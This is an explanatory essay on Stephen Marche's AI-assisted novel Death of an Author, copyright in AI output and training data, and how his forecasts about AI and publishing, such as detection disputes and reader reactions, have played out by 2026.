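In 2022 Marche told The Big Story, "If you use this stuff and change it, you own it," comparing AI images to edited photographs. He was less sure whether OpenAI kept any rights. A company can use its terms of service to give up its own claim to an output, but not to create a copyright that the law doesn't provide.

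In 2023 Marche said he was "legally" the book's author, though "a machine wrote it based on my instructions". He told Penn that the law was "a totally gray area" but that he had "a moral right" to the book, because everyone knew he had made it and nobody else was entitled to it. In Canadian law, moral rights are an author's rights to be credited and to object to distortion of the work. Marche seems to have meant, more simply, that it would be unfair for anyone else to take the book.

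Marche also pointed out that it took people a long time to work out who owned a photograph. The US Supreme Court settled that in an 1884 case about a portrait of Oscar Wilde. It held that the photographer, Napoleon Sarony, was an author because he had decided what the picture would look like by posing Wilde, choosing the costume and arranging the light. American officials now ask whether people who use AI have made the same kind of decisions.

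In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025), the main official statement on the question, the U.S. Copyright Office concluded that copyright can protect AI output only where a human author has determined enough of its expressive elements. A person can own text of his own that remains perceptible in the result, as well as his creative arrangements and modifications of the output. He can't own the output merely because he wrote the prompt, even if he revised it until something acceptable appeared. The Office regards such revision as "re-rolling the dice", according to the Copyright Alliance's *Summary of the USCO Copyright and AI Report; Part 2*, because it gives the user more results to choose from but no more control over any of them. The Office left open a different conclusion if prompts ever come to control the expression closely.

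The courts have so far decided only the easy case, in which an AI is named as the sole author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler listed his AI system that way for an image, and in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025) a federal appeals court held that a human being must author a work "in the first instance". The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Assessing Human Authorship in AI-Generated Works*. Marche has a much better claim than Thaler, since he doesn't say that the machine worked alone. Using a pen name doesn't weaken his legal claim, but his statement that "a machine wrote it" might.

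*Allen v. Perlmutter* is closer to Marche's situation. Jason Allen made a picture with the image generator Midjourney, altered it in Photoshop, and won a prize at the 2022 Colorado State Fair. He says that his prompting, selecting and revising made him its author. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Copyrighting AI and Art* explains that he also accuses the U.S. Copyright Office of a double standard, because photographers get copyright even when chance affects the result. In the Office's *Defendants' Response to Plaintiff's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), government lawyers reply that Allen supplied ideas and picked his favourite from the results. They add that he could probably have registered the picture if he had disclaimed the part Midjourney made, and that the Office has registered thousands of works created using AI. The court had not ruled when Romano Law published *AI-Assisted Art Faces Another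 Copyright Test* in July 2026.

Under the Office's approach, Marche would probably own these parts of *Death of an Author*:

- The passages he wrote himself, if they are long enough. Copyright doesn't cover a changed name or a short phrase.
- The plot and characters, as far as he worked them out in detail and they are recognisable in the text. He can't own the general idea of a murdered novelist, or what he took from Sherlock Holmes.
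- The selection and arrangement of the generated passages. In 2024 the Office registered a novel that Elisa Shupe had made with ChatGPT, and limited the claim to "selection, coordination, and arrangement" of the generated text.

Marche probably doesn't own most of the individual sentences, including the one about pushing buttons. Telling Sudowrite to make a passage "more active" is another prompt, so the result doesn't count as his own modification. The commission again weakened his claim, because he would have had a stronger one if he had rewritten the sentences by hand. Selling copies of the whole book would probably infringe his rights, but copying a machine-made paragraph might not. His 2022 rule therefore goes too far, since a person who changes an output owns only the changes. If Allen wins, Marche's claim to the rest would become much stronger.

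### Training data

Whether Marche owns his book is a separate question from whether AI companies were entitled to copy other people's books to train their models. He suggests that people who object to the copying misunderstand how artists work. "Am I then ripping off these people?" he asked The Big Story in 2022, after saying that he had read every book by Dickens and done a PhD in Shakespeare. The Writers Guild of America, on strike in 2023, took the opposite view, claiming that "plagiarism is a feature of the AI process". Marche told Penn that people who call it plagiarism "haven't used this tech for five minutes". He cited the hundreds of billions of parameters (internal numbers) in a model as evidence of how thoroughly it transforms the material it is trained on.

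Chiang replies that a language model is not a writer and has no intention to communicate, so it doesn't learn from books as a writer does. He compares its user to a student who hands in a five-page quotation as her essay, and he thinks rewording the passage until nobody can identify the source would not change what she had done. This comparison is too harsh on Marche, who planned his book and whose critics have not identified a copied passage in it. But a book can be free of plagiarism even if the company behind the software broke the law, and using the software, even for years, wouldn't reveal whether it had.

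American judges have disagreed about Marche's comparison with reading. In June 2025 William Alsup, ruling in a case against Anthropic, compared its models to readers who hope to become writers, and held that training them on books was fair use, a legal exception that allows some copying without permission. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected that kind of comparison because a person who learns to write from books can't produce competing works on anything like the scale a model can. He thought such copying would often be illegal, but ruled for Meta because the authors suing it had failed to present the right evidence.

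Alsup also held that Anthropic had no right to build a library of pirated books, even if it could lawfully train on books. The company settled that claim for $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026).

In February 2025, a court ruled against Ross Intelligence, which had trained its legal search tool on material from its competitor Thomson Reuters. Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* describes the decision as the first American ruling on fair use in AI training. An appeals court also ruled against Ross in September 2026, but distinguished the company's tool from generative AI.

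The lawsuits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI, whose models Marche used most, were still pending in November 2026. The US Justice Department had filed a brief supporting OpenAI's fair use defence against the New York Times. Masnick (2026), in *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, agreed with the brief's legal analysis but distrusted the department's motives.

Hip-hop, Marche's favourite comparison, went through a similar dispute. In 1991 a federal judge ruled against the rapper Biz Markie for using part of a Gilbert O'Sullivan song without permission, and record companies have generally insisted on licences for samples since.

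## What did Marche predict for writing and publishing, and what has happened?

Several of Marche's forecasts had come true by late 2026, including that readers would routinely ask whether a person had written a text, that polished prose would stop being evidence of effort, and that fear of AI would dominate for a while. He had so far been wrong in expecting readers to come to treat AI like spellcheck or film effects. Whether AI will replace writers is still undecided, and some of his other forecasts have no deadline, so nobody can call them wrong yet.

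### "The reverse Turing test"

In June 2021 Marche wrote in Literary Hub that "the reverse Turing test will become an everyday question". He meant that readers would ask how they could know a conscious being had written any given text, and he thought they would often use software to find out. His example was a 61-page "Barack Obama book" that climbed Amazon's rankings after Obama's memoir came out. Many people suspected a machine had written it, and researchers at Harvard and the MIT-IBM Watson laboratory had built a tool that could test such suspicions.

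The dispute over the 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize was a large-scale version of this test. In May the Commonwealth Foundation announced five regional winners from 7,806 entries, and the literary magazine Granta published their stories online. Scroll.in reported that the writer and researcher Nabeel S. Qureshi then pointed to passages in Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove" that looked to him like ChatGPT's work. According to a 2026 Substack essay by Lvovsky, the supposed signs were mostly habits of style, such as grouping items in threes. Longreads (2026), summarising an Atlantic article by Vauhini Vara, reported that Pangram, a commercial AI detector, flagged three of the five winning stories.

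Nazir denied using AI. Lvovsky reports that he attributed his style to writing by speech-to-text, which he does because of a health condition. Granta's publisher, Rausing (2026), showed the story to Anthropic's chatbot Claude, which answered that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" but identified two passages as oddly specific for a model. Rausing thought the prize might have gone to "an instance of AI plagiarism" and added that "perhaps we never will know".

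The Foundation spent a month interviewing all five winners and examining working drafts, time-stamped documents and notes. It did not run the stories through a detector, because it had concerns about ownership and consent and thought detectors could not be conclusive on their own. On 22 June, the Foundation's director-general announced in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* (Farook, 2026) that it was "satisfied that AI was not used to write the winning stories". By then Granta had decided to stop publishing the prize's winners. Nazir won the overall prize on 30 June. The Foundation later postponed the opening of the 2027 competition to January while it reviews the rules, according to its *Commonwealth Short Story Prize* page.

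The only body known to have examined the drafts cleared the writers, and nobody has proved that a machine wrote any of the stories. But the detector's result is hard to dismiss. The Argument's *The literary world is sleepwalking into an AI disaster* cites University of Chicago economists who put Pangram's false positive rate at 0.5% or lower. At that rate, the detector would wrongly flag at most about 39 of 7,806 human-written entries. It is very unlikely that three of those would be among the five winners unless the judges liked the kind of prose that fools the detector. An informal check by Vara counts against that explanation. Jenna Russell, a researcher at Pangram, told her that none of the prize's winners from before 2025 appeared to be AI-written. However, Russell works for the company that makes the detector, and its error rate for literary fiction or dictated prose may be higher than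 the one the economists measured.

Outsiders can run the stories through Pangram, but they can't check what the Foundation says about the drafts. Many have relied on their own judgement instead. Kevin Jared Hosein, a regional winner in 2015, wrote, "You have human eyes. You will be the jury," according to Global Voices' *The Serpent in the Code* (2026).

Editors face the same question with less evidence. In *On AI, in EPOCH and Elsewhere*, J. Robert Lennon describes learning that his literary magazine had published a piece plagiarised from a friend's work. The friend believed that the plagiarist had asked an AI to change the details. Lennon had read the original but didn't recognise the copy. He now says there is "literally no way" for the magazine to know whether a submission is AI-assisted.

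### Effort, and the college essay

In 2021, Marche also predicted that "written communication will no longer be evidence of effort or consideration or thought". Good spelling had once been a sign of education and was now a sign that someone had used a spellchecker. He expected the same to happen to style.

This has come true, and polish can now count against a writer. In Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 collection of comments from fourteen authors, Sheree Joseph complains that detectors have rated pre-AI writing as 98 percent likely to be machine-made because it was so polished. Readers still care about effort, though. Lennon quotes the screenwriter Lila Byock on an "implicit contract" under which an artist spends far more time making a work than the audience spends on it. The Commonwealth Foundation could no longer find proof of that effort in the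 prose, so it looked at drafts and time stamps.

In December 2022, a week after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Marche applied the same idea to universities in an Atlantic essay, "The College Essay Is Dead". He wrote that the undergraduate essay had been central to humanities teaching for generations, and that this "entire tradition is about to be disrupted from the ground up" (quoted in O'Toole, 2022, *Disagreement about AI and education*). The next day Daniel Lametti argued in Slate that the college essay wasn't doomed.

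The disruption came, but the title overstates it as a death. A student in a New York Magazine story, excerpted by Longreads (2025), said of writing an essay with ChatGPT, "You just don't really have to think that much." One student's account can't show how common this is. Lennon, who also teaches writing, says he can't ignore AI as a professor. He says teachers can bring students back to basic principles, though this can take a lot of work.

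### A marginal art and a new medium

In 2022 Marche wrote in Literary Hub that AI art would "probably remain small and marginal in the short term", as film had in its first few decades. He predicted that AI art would later become "an entirely new artistic medium". He also worried that the technology was advancing so fast that any artistic practice built on it might become obsolete before maturing.

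The first part holds so far for work presented as AI art. In the best-known literary disputes of 2026, the writers denied that they had used AI to write. The first part holds less well for machine text sold commercially. Lvovsky mentions novels published with prompts accidentally left in, and steady reports of self-published genre titles that are largely machine-made. At an airport, Anna Goldsworthy, one of the fourteen authors in Kill Your Darlings, picked up a book whose author boasted of producing four books with ChatGPT in the time one used to take. Marche had expected experimenters to develop something new, but much of the growth has come from people making familiar kinds of books faster.

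The form of the new medium is undecided and may stay so for a long time. Marche told Penn in 2023 that almost 200 years passed after the invention of the printing press before anyone thought to use it for a continuous narrative voice. A forecast on that timescale can't be proved wrong within his lifetime.

### Rote writing and writers' jobs

Marche told Penn that AI would replace "rote linguistic tasks", such as writing a professor's letter of recommendation, which is already formulaic. He didn't think it would replace writers, just as Photoshop had not replaced designers. Lit Hub's *All Writing is Failure*, an undated introduction to a podcast interview with him, summarised his view by saying that generative AI would become "the pocket calculator of language".

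Some writers and publishers do use AI this way. The novelist and translator Isabelle Li told Kill Your Darlings that she finds it handy for preliminary research and drafting minutes, but wouldn't write with it. Hachette, one of the largest publishers in the United States, uses AI for tasks it calls "operational" rather than "creative", according to Publishers Weekly's *While AI Discourse Rages, Publishing Has More Questions Than Answers* (2026). In its guidance to authors, Hachette mentions generating short marketing texts and admits the distinction can be difficult to define.

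Surveys differ widely on how many writers use AI. A November 2025 survey for the agency Gotham Ghostwriters found that 61 percent of writers and 42 percent of fiction authors did, while an Authors Guild poll found 13 percent. Lvovsky, who compares the figures, attributes the gap to who answered, since the Guild's respondents were more traditionally literary. People who ghostwrite for executives also count as writers, and they have many more formulaic tasks to hand over than novelists do. The 61 percent figure also covers any use of AI in the writing process, from looking up a fact to generating chapters, so it doesn't measure how much published fiction AI wrote.

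Figures on use also can't settle whether AI is replacing writers, since a person can adopt the tools and lose work to them in the same year. Lvovsky argues that writers who earn a living from conventional genre fiction and work for hire are most at risk, because much of what they sell is already formulaic. This exposes a weakness in Marche's forecast, which treated rote language and creative writing as separate even though he chose a murder mystery for *Death of an Author* because the genre was formulaic. If AI replaces rote writing and some novels are rote, it will replace some novelists. It is not yet clear whether that part of his forecast will hold.

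### Will readers stop noticing?

Penn asked Marche whether readers could tell that AI had written something, and whether they would care. Marche hoped they would sometimes know and be "okay with it", but thought they would mostly forget, as they forget that a text was spellchecked. He said people complain about bad computer effects in films because they notice those, but "95% of the time" nobody notices the effects.

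Marche had a point about noticing machine prose, since many experienced readers couldn't tell it from human prose in the winning Commonwealth stories. At least seven people read each story during the judging. If Pangram was right to flag three of the stories as machine-written, those readers missed it, and if Pangram was wrong, many people online mistook human prose for a machine's.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (2025), a controlled study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, points the same way. The researchers fine-tuned models (trained them further) on human authors' books. Lvovsky reports that this cut the rate at which detection software caught the models' creative writing from 97 percent to 3 percent, and readers preferred the results to expert human writing. A detector that rarely mislabels human writing may therefore still miss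 most text from such a model. The finding is about specially trained models and does not show that readers prefer an ordinary chatbot's writing, but it fits Marche's experience that examples worked better than descriptions.

But readers object when they learn or suspect that a book was written with AI. Mia Ballard initially self-published her horror novel *Shy Girl*. Hachette released it in Britain in autumn 2025 and planned an American edition from its Orbit imprint for the following spring. For months, readers raised concerns about the prose. In March 2026, shortly after the New York Times approached Hachette with evidence of AI use, the company cancelled the American edition and discontinued the British one. According to the Times, as quoted in The Week's *Shy Girl and the ‘uncertain new era’ of AI books*, this appeared to be the first commercial novel that a major publisher had withdrawn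 because of such evidence.

By Ballard's own account, AI had some part in *Shy Girl*, but how much it wrote and who was responsible are still in dispute. The A.V. Club's *Hachette yanks horror novel Shy Girl from shelves*, citing the Times, reports that Hachette investigated and concluded that AI had generated large portions of the book. Publishers Weekly refers only to "strong suspicions". Ballard told the Times that her writing was original and that a friend who edited the book had used generative AI without her knowledge.

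The comparison with film effects fails here, because audiences know that films use computers and buy tickets anyway. Scandals include only the cases that somebody noticed, so Marche could be right that a good deal of machine prose passes without comment. But the more important part of his forecast was that readers would not care, and that has not happened.

### Fear, and what to tell a publisher

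"I think the fear will probably dominate for a while," Marche said in the same interview, and it has. In March 2026 about ten thousand authors signed *Don't Steal This Book* to protest a proposed British copyright exception for AI training. The book consists of 88 pages of their names followed by blank pages. In May the Nobel laureate Olga Tokarczuk said she had asked an AI model what songs her characters might have danced to. News outlets ran headlines claiming that she had used AI to write her novel, and she had to explain that she had written it herself.

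Marche called the fear a "panic spiral" that would pass once people realised AI was a tool. This describes the reaction to Tokarczuk fairly well, but the ten thousand authors were objecting to companies using their books without permission or payment, and using the tool wouldn't remove that objection.

Marche's advice to authors has held up better than many of his forecasts. He told Penn's listeners to be "very clear" with any publisher that they were using AI, and not to use it if the publisher objected. Hachette asks authors to disclose their use of AI, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Hachette Book Group shelves “Shy Girl” horror novel* (2026). The literary agent Jennifer Weltz told Publishers Weekly that a lack of communication and transparency was what went wrong in the *Shy Girl* case. Ballard says she didn't know about the AI use and, if so, she could not have disclosed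 it.

### Plots and unfinished books

*StoryScope* (2026) is the best recent evidence on Marche's complaint that AI is bad at plots. In it, Russell (the researcher Vara consulted) and colleagues at the University of Maryland compared more than 60,000 stories from five leading models with stories by people. They ignored style and scored features such as who drives the plot and how the story handles time. These features alone distinguished human from machine stories with 93 percent accuracy.

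The machine stories were tidier than the human ones. Lvovsky reports that the protagonist was firmly in charge of the resolution in 69 percent of the machine stories and 46 percent of the human ones, and that the narrator stated the moral in 77 percent of the machine stories and 52 percent of the human ones. Human writers used more flashbacks and more revelations that changed the meaning of earlier scenes. When the researchers compared six stories written from the same prompt, one by a human and five by machines, the human story was the most unusual 58 percent of the time, compared with about 17 percent expected by chance.

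The study largely supports Marche's judgement for the models of early 2026, which can produce a complete but predictable plot. It measured how their stories differ from human ones, though, not how good they are, and plenty of good stories are tidy. The classifier did worst on mystery and detective fiction, where human plots are most like a machine's. Lvovsky suggests that even there, a person might open at a funeral and work backwards, while a model starts with the first clue. Marche himself planned the opening of *Death of an Author*, which begins with an invitation to a funeral.

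Marche's explanation for the weakness, that the programs only repeat what has come before, is less well supported. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) tested one model, OLMo-32B, at four stages of its development by having it continue the openings of real stories. The continuations became more alike and less emotionally intense with each stage of the training that turns a text predictor into a helpful assistant. All four versions had learned from existing text, so at least some of the sameness comes from how developers train assistants, which they could change.

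Marche also told Penn that he "absolutely" expected people to use AI to complete unfinished books by writers with clear styles, such as Jane Austen and P. G. Wodehouse. He set no date, so this forecast is undecided. Even the style would be hard to match. *Temporal Flattening* (2026), which followed 412 authors from 2012 to 2024, found that their writing changed measurably. A model that had learned Austen's style from her finished novels would lack information about how it was changing when she abandoned *Sanditon* in 1817.
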